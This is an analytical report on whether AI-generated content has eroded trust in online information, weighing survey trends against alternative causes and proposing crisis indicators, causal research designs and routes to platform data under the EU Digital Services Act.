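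Internet Society's *The State of User Privacy and Trust Online* (2019) reports that 74 per cent of users said they trusted the internet in 2019. By 2021 the share had fallen 11 points to 63 per cent, according to Ipsos' *Internet users’ trust in the Internet has dropped significantly since 2019*. Part of the fall may come from a change in the countries covered, since Ipsos interviewed 25,229 people in 2019 and 14,519 in 2021. But trust also fell within individual countries, by 12 points in the United States, 18 in Brazil and 26 in Poland. Japan was the exception, with a rise of 7 points.

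The two steepest falls in online trust, this one and Pew's 12-point drop for social media between July 2019 and June 2021, happened before ChatGPT's release. Ipsos did its interviews in November 2021. Comparable surveys from after the release are hard to find, so it is unclear whether the decline continued, stopped or reversed.

The question is also very broad. Ipsos asked people whether they agreed with the statement "Overall, I trust the Internet" (*Trust in the Internet*, 2022). Someone could disagree because of false news, stolen passwords or advertisers who track them across sites. Among people who distrusted the internet in 2019, 81 per cent blamed cybercriminals and 75 per cent blamed social media (Internet Society, 2019). In 2021, 79 per cent of all respondents were worried about their privacy. The answers therefore reflect fears about what others might do to users at least as much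 as doubts about what users read.

### Asking about AI directly

AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a survey of 1,036 American adults by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, asked about AI by name. Thirty-four per cent expected AI to make it harder to know what information about the government is true, 22 per cent expected it to make this easier and 43 per cent expected no difference. People were far more hopeful about complicated information, which 46 per cent thought AI would make easier to understand.

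These answers are predictions. AP-NORC also asks how hard people find it now to know whether information is true, and the answers have hardly changed since 2020. That year, 30 per cent said it was difficult, compared with 28 per cent in both 2024 and 2026. The 2019 figure was much higher, at 47 per cent, but a change in the way the survey was run is a likely explanation for the drop, because people also found it much easier in 2020 than in 2019 to find facts and to tell them from opinions.

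Election information became harder to judge. The share of people who found it easy to know whether information about the coming election was true fell from 38 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2026. The share who found it easy to learn how to register to vote also fell by eight points, from 71 to 63 per cent. AI-generated content probably didn't cause that second decline, so it may not explain the first either. Midterm elections attract less coverage than presidential ones, which could make all kinds of information about them harder to find.

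Americans have become less suspicious of answers from AI tools. In 2024, 64 per cent had little or no confidence that information from chatbots or AI search results was reliable and factual. By 2026 that share had dropped to 49 per cent, although only 9 per cent were very confident.

The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, which seems to contradict this, covers a Quinnipiac University poll in which 81 per cent of people wanted a human doctor to evaluate medical scans alongside AI, even if AI had proved more accurate. But people can want a doctor's opinion as well and still think the AI is probably right.

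Polls that ask people to remember how their trust has changed are weaker evidence. Talker Research ran one in 2025 for World, the iris-scanning project, which benefits if people worry about bots. Respondents guessed that half of the news stories they saw online contained some AI. People who have just been asked about bots and fake reviews may well remember trusting the internet more than they did. Pew avoids this problem by asking people about their current trust, and its figures for social media show no fall since 2022.

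### Is AI the cause?

The simplest test is whether trust fell faster after ChatGPT's release than before it.

| Series | Early reading | Last reading before ChatGPT | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute, most news | 44% (2018) | 42% (2022) | 37% |
| Gallup, mass media | 32% (2016) | 34% (2022) | 33% |
| Pew, national news | 76% (2016) | 61% (2022) | 62% |
| Pew, social media | 34% (2016) | 33% (2022) | 38% |
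| Ipsos, the internet | 74% (2019) | 63% (2021) | No comparable reading |

Only the Reuters Institute's series fits the AI explanation, but its drop from 42 to 40 per cent appeared in a survey taken a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, too soon for AI content to have had much effect. Trust then held steady for two years while AI text spread across the web. In Britain, one of the original 12 countries, trust fell from 51 per cent in 2015 to 34 per cent in 2022, and was 35 per cent in 2025.

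The best case for an AI effect rests on the latest year, but the evidence from that year is mixed. Convincing AI video reached the general public in late 2025, and the next Digital News Report found less trust and more concern about fakes. On this view, AI text had little effect on trust, which fell once people could no longer believe footage. The hypothesis is reasonable, and one year of data can't refute it. But by September 2026, when Americans had lived with these videos for about a year, both Pew and Gallup had found that Americans' trust in news had risen.

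The differences between the parties also suggest a cause other than AI content. Pew found that between August 2022 and September 2026, trust in national news rose from 42 to 50 per cent among Republicans and fell from 77 to 73 per cent among Democrats. Trust in social media rose by ten points among Republicans and by two among Democrats. Both groups use the same search engines and much the same apps, so if AI content were the main influence, their trust should have moved in roughly the same direction. More likely, Republicans changed their minds about who runs the platforms and whom the news favours.

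A comparison between countries would be better still, but nobody has measured how much AI content people see in each one. According to NUNS's *2026 Digital News Report*, a summary from the European Federation of Journalists, trust fell by nine points in Ireland and held steady in Germany and the Nordic countries. Germans and Swedes can use the same AI video apps as the Irish, so access to those apps alone doesn't explain the difference. AI text is more common on English-language pages than on others, which fits the fall in Ireland but not the rise in trust in the United States.

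The largest fall was in the Philippines, where trust dropped from 38 to 28 per cent in a year. Chua, who writes the country's profile for the Digital News Report, describes deep political divisions, lawsuits and online harassment against journalists, and killings of reporters. Concern about what is real and fake barely moved, from 67 to 66 per cent, and weekly use of chatbots for news stayed at 9 per cent. If AI fakes had caused the fall in trust, concern about fakes should have risen. Trust had been at 27 per cent in 2020, so the 2026 drop reversed almost all of a recovery that had continued well after ChatGPT's release.

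Pressure on the press has grown in the United States too. Vigers (2026) reports in *U.S. Media Freedom* that 69 per cent of Americans think their media have a lot of freedom, the lowest share Gallup has recorded. People who think a government is pressuring journalists have a reason unrelated to deepfakes to trust the news less.

The American surveys rule out a visible collapse in trust in the first four years, but none of this evidence rules out an effect as small as that of the Süddeutsche Zeitung's picture quiz. AP-NORC's margin of error is 4.1 points, so its survey would miss a change of that size, and even in a larger survey, a swing in partisan feeling could easily hide it. Trust might also have risen further in the United States without AI.

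### When people switch sources

Average trust can also fall without anyone changing their opinion of any source, as the Reuters Institute points out. Suppose 60 per cent of people's news use is of sources that 50 per cent of people trust, such as established newspapers and broadcasters. The other 40 per cent is of sources that 20 per cent trust, such as social media. Average trust is then

(0.60 × 50) + (0.40 × 20) = 38 per cent.

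If people later get only 45 per cent of their news from the trusted sources and 55 per cent from the others, the average becomes

(0.45 × 50) + (0.55 × 20) = 33.5 per cent.

Overall trust has fallen by 4.5 points, although people trust each source exactly as much as before. The fall equals the shift in use (15 points) multiplied by the gap in trust between the two kinds of source (30 points).

News use has shifted in this direction. In 2026, social media and video networks overtook both television and news organisations' own sites and apps as a source of news for the first time, reaching 54 per cent of people across the 48 markets. Only 22 per cent trust news on social media.

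But the effect is probably too small to account for all of the 2026 fall. If half of people trust the established sources and 22 per cent trust social media, the gap is 28 points. To lower the average by three points, social media's share of news use would have to grow by about 11 points in one year. People don't usually change their habits that quickly, though a shift of that size is quite plausible over a decade.

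The Philippine figures allow a rough check of how much of the ten-point fall in trust the move to social media could explain. Trust in individual news brands there was broadly stable, at around 60 per cent for many of them, while 19 per cent of people trusted news on social media. Between 2025 and 2026, weekly use of social media for news rose from 66 to 70 per cent, while weekly use of television, print, radio and news sites all fell. Social media's share of these combined uses grew from 34 to 39 per cent. Multiplying that five-point shift by the 41-point gap in trust gives a fall of about two points. Weekly use does not measure hours spent, so the true shift may have been larger, but it would have to be about five times as large to explain the whole fall.

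The calculation also assumes that people answer based on the news they come across. Someone who takes "most news" to mean journalists in general would give the same answer whichever app they use. That could help explain how Filipinos lost trust in "news" but kept their opinion of the outlets they know, since attacks on the press can damage the profession's reputation without changing what viewers think of a favourite newsreader.

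AI could still contribute to the switch in sources. Cheap AI videos give people more to watch on platforms and could draw them away from news sites, which would lower average trust even if the videos fooled no one. But the move to platforms was well under way before 2022. In the Philippines, the share of people who watched news video on a news site or app has almost halved since 2020.

### Using what they say they distrust

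People keep using sources they say they don't trust. In the AP-NORC survey, 42 per cent of Americans got information about the government from social media every day, but only 12 per cent trusted it a great deal or quite a bit. Across the 48 markets the Reuters Institute surveyed, weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7 to 10 per cent in a year, while only one in five people trusted the chatbots' answers.

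Some of this gap comes from which answers pollsters count as trust. AP-NORC's 12 per cent excludes another 23 per cent who trust social media "a moderate amount". Adding them gives 35 per cent, close to Pew's 38 per cent for "a lot of" or "some" trust.

Some of it also comes from asking people who don't use the source. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that 44 per cent of active users trust AI-generated news. If those users are the 10 per cent who get news from chatbots each week, about 17 per cent of everyone else trusts it. Either people who already trust chatbots are more likely to try them, or using them builds trust. Trust in social media follows a similar pattern by age. Pew found that 52 per cent of Americans under 30 trust information from social media, compared with 25 per cent of those aged 65 and over, who use it less for news.

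Even so, many people use sources they distrust, and for good reasons. Creators and influencers appeal to Filipinos mainly because they are entertaining and easy to understand, according to Chua, and only 22 per cent consider them more trustworthy than traditional news brands. A person can enjoy watching an influencer discuss a corruption scandal while believing very little of it.

Trust in news can also rise while people follow it less. In the Philippines, trust rose from 27 to 38 per cent between 2020 and 2025, but the share of people who looked at the news several times a day fell from 63 to 50 per cent.

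Neither surveys nor usage figures directly measure online trust, in the sense of willingness to rely on what one finds online. Surveys record people's opinion of a broad category such as "news" or "the internet", and usage figures record what they open. Reliance shows in what people do when they need to know whether something is true. When AP-NORC asked Americans where they would go first to check a story about the midterm elections, 37 per cent chose an internet search. National television came second, at 8 per cent.

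## What measurements would show a crisis

In a 2026 issue brief, the UN describes the global information ecosystem as "at a crisis point" and warns that AI is speeding up its decline. Testing that claim requires first defining a crisis. Trust surveys can't show whether there is one, because a fall in trust may be harmful, harmless or even sensible.

### Three definitions

The simplest definition of a crisis is a threshold, such as fewer than 30 per cent of a country's people trusting most news. Anyone can check this against a survey, but the result depends on which survey they choose. A threshold of 50 per cent would put the United States in crisis by Gallup's latest figure (33 per cent) but not by Pew's figure for national news (62 per cent). Countries near the threshold would also keep crossing it. At 30 per cent, the Philippines would have been in crisis in 2020, out of it by 2025 and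 in crisis again in 2026.

A threshold for accuracy would be closer to what people fear, but it needs far more fact-checking than anyone now does. To measure an error rate of about 5 per cent to within one percentage point, fact-checkers would need to check roughly 1,800 independent claims each time. The study of new websites by Dolezal and colleagues had at most about 30 claims a month.

Another definition of a crisis is loss of function, where people can no longer settle ordinary factual questions with reasonable effort. These come up in daily life, such as whether a bridge is open or whether two medicines are safe together. Some are urgent, and a resident who can't find out whether a levee has broken may drown. Other questions, such as who wrote a short story, may stay unsettled without much harm. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* recounts that in October 2026 the Caine Prize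 for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI.

Researchers could measure this cost by giving a random sample of people questions with known answers and timing them. The time spent per correct answer is

*c* = *t* / *a*

where *t* is the average time per question and *a* is the share of answers that are correct. People who take 4 minutes and get 90 per cent right spend about 4.4 minutes per correct answer. If they later take 8 minutes and get 70 per cent right, they spend 11.4. The weakness of this definition is that somebody has to choose the questions and decide what cost is reasonable, though they can at least do so before they see any results.

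The third definition counts only changes that don't reverse. It excludes brief shocks such as an election hoax, so it suits a claim about a whole decade. But a permanent change can be harmless. For example, readers may permanently stop treating a long, polished article as a sign of careful research, and they would be right to do so. Permanence is also hard to confirm, but researchers could check whether a change persists after its suspected cause is gone, such as whether a service's users still reject genuine footage two years after it removes most of its AI videos.

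### Four hard cases

If half of all new articles were AI-made but nobody read them, people could still settle their questions as easily as before, so there would be no loss of function. Someone who set a threshold for AI's share of articles could still call this a crisis, and the change might well be permanent. The main doubt is whether the articles are really unread, because a chatbot can draw on a page that no person has opened and repeat its mistakes to thousands of users.

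Trust can also fall because sources deserve less of it. Suppose several newspapers start publishing unchecked AI articles and their readers notice. Defining a crisis by a trust threshold would mean treating the readers' good judgement as the problem. Whether there is a loss of function depends on what else they can read. If other newspapers still check their facts, readers can switch easily. If hardly any do, the crisis is in the reporting, and a campaign to restore trust would make things worse.

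Misplaced trust is hardest to detect with surveys when trust stays high. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes millions of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram that generated billions of impressions in the EU. One tactic was to use AI-made or altered content in which public figures seemed to have profited from an investment. The finding is preliminary, and the announcement doesn't give the number of advertisements that used AI or the amount of money people lost. But people lose money to such scams because they trust them, so a high trust score would not be reassuring.

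A test of function would detect misplaced trust only if researchers checked whether participants' answers were correct. Responses to AP-NORC's question about how hard people find it to know what is true have been steady since 2020, but they could also have stayed steady if people had become confidently wrong. The test should include situations in which nobody tells participants to be careful, because people who don't suspect a scam won't check for one.

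In the last case, trust moves from strangers to known brands, as the Süddeutsche Zeitung's experiment suggests it might. Average trust in online content could fall below any threshold and stay there while most people found reliable answers as easily as before. That would be a large change but not a crisis for them. It could be a crisis for people who can't afford a subscription, and it would hurt honest but unknown newcomers. A national average can hide the effects on both groups, so researchers should report results separately for people with no paid news source.

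Loss of function is the best measure in these cases because it depends on what people can find out rather than on how they feel or who wrote the text. A claim about a decade also needs a minimum duration. One proposal is to call it a crisis when the time people take to find a correct answer has at least doubled in several countries and stayed that high for three years. A three-week failure during an epidemic could cause deaths, but it would be an emergency rather than a decade-scale shift.

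### Six indicators

The thresholds in this table are proposals. They are deliberately large, so that ordinary variation from year to year is unlikely to trigger them.

| Indicator | What it measures | Does a series exist? | Proposed sign of a crisis | What would count against one | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI share weighted by viewing | How much of what people watch and read is AI-made | No, only one-off tests and links as a stand-in | Over half of news and health viewing, with more errors than human work | Under 10% for three years, or no more errors than human work | Detectors miss newer models |
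| Discernment on a fixed yearly test | The gap between belief in true and false items | Apparently not | The gap shrinks by 10 points in three years | A steady or growing gap | Old test items become familiar |
| Rejection of true items | How often people call true items false | Apparently not | A rise of 10 points in three years | No rise, or one that fades within a year | Taking a test makes people suspicious |
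| Time or money spent on verification | The cost of reaching a correct answer | Only for a few organisations | The cost doubles and stays there for three years | A steady cost with no loss of accuracy | Spending falls when people give up checking |
| Closure of open channels | Whether strangers can still submit work | No, only separate announcements | A quarter of a field's channels close for over a year | Most reopen, or others replace them | Good submissions can overload a channel too |
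| People leaving services | Whether people stop using a source | Yes, user counts and audience surveys | A fifth leave within two years because of fakes and find no substitute | Steady use, or a move to more reliable sources | People keep using what they distrust |

The viewing figures matter mainly because they help explain changes in the other indicators. If the share of viewing that goes to AI content doubled while discernment held steady and people rejected no more true items than before, people would be coping with the increase. If they rejected far more true items while seeing hardly any AI content, warnings or politics would be more likely causes than the AI content itself.

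The yearly test would cost little compared with most of this research. If people's scores typically differ from the average by 20 points, samples of 2,000 people a year would measure the change between two years to within about 1.2 points. Choosing the fakes would be harder. A test that always used fakes from 2026 would show whether people had changed, but would give little evidence of how they would cope with fakes from 2030. If the fakes were new each year, a lower score could mean that people had become worse judges or that the software had improved. Researchers could keep half the items and replace the rest each year, then report the two scores separately. They would also have to keep the old items secret, or participants would learn the answers.

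Time spent on verification needs the most careful interpretation. Clarkesworld's editor spends more time on suspicious stories than he used to, yet the magazine still works. If he stopped checking, he would save time but the magazine would get worse. Measuring the time spent per correct answer avoids mistaking carelessness for improvement, because careless checking gets a smaller share of answers right. This measure works only where somebody knows the right answer, and a charity's registration number is easier to confirm than the authorship of a story.

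Only companies' user counts already cover many years, but they are probably the least useful of these series. Many people rely on social media despite distrusting it, so a stable count is weak evidence against a crisis. A fall would be more informative if researchers also asked former users why they left and what they used instead.

### Tying a change to AI

Even if measurements showed a crisis, AI content might not be the cause. To check, researchers could follow several thousand people for two years, record with their consent what appears on their screens, and repeat the discernment test every few months. If AI content is the cause, scores should change most among the people who see the most of it.

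Comparing changes in trust is better than comparing levels, because people who watch short videos for hours probably differed from newspaper readers long before AI video existed. Even then, distrust may lead to exposure, since someone who loses faith in newspapers may turn to video feeds and see more AI content there. Repeated tests would help show which came first.

Researchers can also compare platforms or countries that adopt AI content at different times. Economists call the calculation difference-in-differences:

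effect = (*A*₂ − *A*₁) − (*B*₂ − *B*₁)

*A*₁ and *A*₂ are the results before and after AI content arrives on platform A, and *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the results on the same dates on platform B, where it hasn't arrived. In an invented example, the share of true items that users reject rises from 30 to 38 per cent on A and from 30 to 33 per cent on B. The estimated effect is (*A*₂ − *A*₁) − (*B*₂ − *B*₁), which is 8 − 3, or 5 percentage points. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the AI content. This is more believable if several years of earlier data show them changing together. Many people use both platforms, though, so some of the effect may spread to B and make the estimate too small.

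One test is to compare people who read mainly in English with people who read mainly in other languages. In February 2023, AI text was only 0.6 percentage points more common on English-only pages than on pages with no English, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. The gap was 6.5 points by January 2025 and 15.8 by August 2026. If AI text makes readers reject true content, that rejection should have risen more among people who read mainly in English, and the difference should have grown fastest since 2025. The comparison would be rough because pages are a poor measure of what people read, the detectors miss more AI text in other languages, and politics in English-speaking countries could also affect what readers reject.

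Changes in the law are easier to date. China's labelling rules took effect in September 2025 and the EU's in August 2026, so researchers could compare users of the same app before and after those dates. But that would test the effect of labels rather than the effect of AI content.

The strongest evidence would come from a randomised experiment. A platform, or a browser extension that volunteers install, could remove AI-made items from the feeds of a randomly chosen half of the participants. After six months, researchers would give everyone the same test. Random assignment would mostly balance out earlier differences between the groups.

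Such an experiment would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in trust as small as the one after the Süddeutsche's picture quiz (about 0.05 standard deviations). It would need more if the software missed some AI items, because the two feeds would then differ by less.

A randomised feed measures how seeing AI content affects a person, so it would also miss any effect that works through other people. A participant whose own feed contains no fakes still hears friends argue about them and reads that nothing online is real. Researchers could reduce this problem by changing the feeds of whole towns instead of individuals, but having fewer units would make the result less precise, and national debate would still reach every town.

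### Who can get the data

Platforms already hold the viewing figures that most of these designs need, but outsiders struggle to get them. *Regulator pushes for online platforms to be 'removed from market'* (Loughlin, 2026) reports that TikTok failed to tell an Irish parliamentary committee how many people had viewed some viral motorway videos. *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* (Boutopoulou, 2026) notes that X ended free access for academic researchers in 2023 and that Meta shut its monitoring tool CrowdTangle a year later. Anyone who relied on either source for a yearly series lost that access just as AI content was spreading.

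Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, its main law on the duties of online platforms, gives researchers a legal right to data from services with more than 45 million users in the EU. Klinger, Ohme and Seiling describe the process in *Open Sesame?*. Researchers request public data, such as politicians' posts, directly from the platform. For non-public data, they apply to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. The regulator in the country where the platform is based, usually Ireland, makes the decision. If it approves a request, the platform can propose changes but can't refuse outright. Non-public data include what people saw in their feeds, which the viewing indicator requires.

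This route opened on 28 October 2025 and had produced little by late 2026. In *If at first you don’t succeed*, Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) describe applying on the first day for TikTok data to study paid political content, prompted by Romania's 2024 presidential election. About 80 working days later, the Irish regulator rejected their team's request on five of seven criteria. One problem was that the team's proof of university employment was in a language that was not official in Ireland. Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that researchers should treat an application as a legal procedure and involve their university's lawyers and security officers from the start.

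By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications from researchers for non-public data, some of them about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). In mid-September, almost eleven months after the procedure began, they still hadn't approved any, as Bruns (2026) noted in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, his summary of a conference talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller.

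Public data are easier to get. Klinger and colleagues report that TikTok accepted 34 per cent of researchers' applications in the second half of 2024 and 76 per cent in the first half of 2025, while YouTube's rate rose from 33 to 61 per cent. Only 17 applicants to X shared their experience, and they waited 69 days on average for a decision. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly over researchers' access. X has since agreed to improve that access, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

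Even if regulators start approving requests, the law will help some of these studies more than others. It now covers ChatGPT, which the EU has designated as a search engine, so researchers could request data on a chatbot that many people use for answers. It doesn't cover magazines or small forums. Researchers who want to compare platforms must apply separately for each one, and their access expires after a fixed period, which complicates a ten-year series. They must also secure funding before they apply, but funders often want to know that the data will be available. Bruns notes that researchers have asked for the results of A/B tests, in which platforms show different versions of a feature to different users. Because those tests are already randomised, they could answer some questions about feeds without a new experiment.

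Regulators can sometimes get data that researchers can't. In October 2026 the High Court in London ruled that TikTok, X and Meta must give the British regulator Ofcom "vast quantitative data" about how they moderate harmful content (Hudson, 2026, *Social media giants must provide ‘vast’ amounts of data to Ofcom*). Ofcom could in principle use the same power to ask about AI content, but its purpose is to enforce the law, and outsiders can check its conclusions only if it publishes enough of the data. The EU requires large platforms to publish yearly risk assessments and outside audits. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a searchable public library of them, which makes it easier to see whether a company reports the same risk year after year, though the companies write the assessments themselves.

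Somebody also has to keep the definitions fixed, and an obvious candidate is the International Panel on the Information Environment, a body of over 250 experts often compared with the UN's climate panel. It already surveys researchers every year. In June 2025, 72 per cent of 438 respondents expected the information environment to get worse over the following year, up from 63 per cent in 2024 and 54 per cent in 2023, according to Sithole's *Rising alarm in the information environment*. These surveys track researchers' growing worry, not whether it is justified. The Panel could do more to settle whether there is a crisis by publishing a fixed test and its thresholds now, before anyone knows the results.

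Web archives are the only source that researchers can use without a platform's permission. Common Crawl keeps publishing new snapshots, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* describes a method designed so that researchers can extend the series with each one. They would need newer examples of AI text to test the detectors, since much of the current test material comes from 2023 models. They would also have to keep adjusting for page length, because detectors work better on longer texts. Pages of 300 words or more grew from 49 to 54 per cent of the sampled web between 2019 and 2026, so the share of flagged pages could rise even if nobody used AI more.

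The top tier of about 900 heavily linked domains is the most useful part of the archive to watch, because the team includes all of them in every snapshot. A jump in AI text there would be more worrying than another rise among millions of obscure sites.
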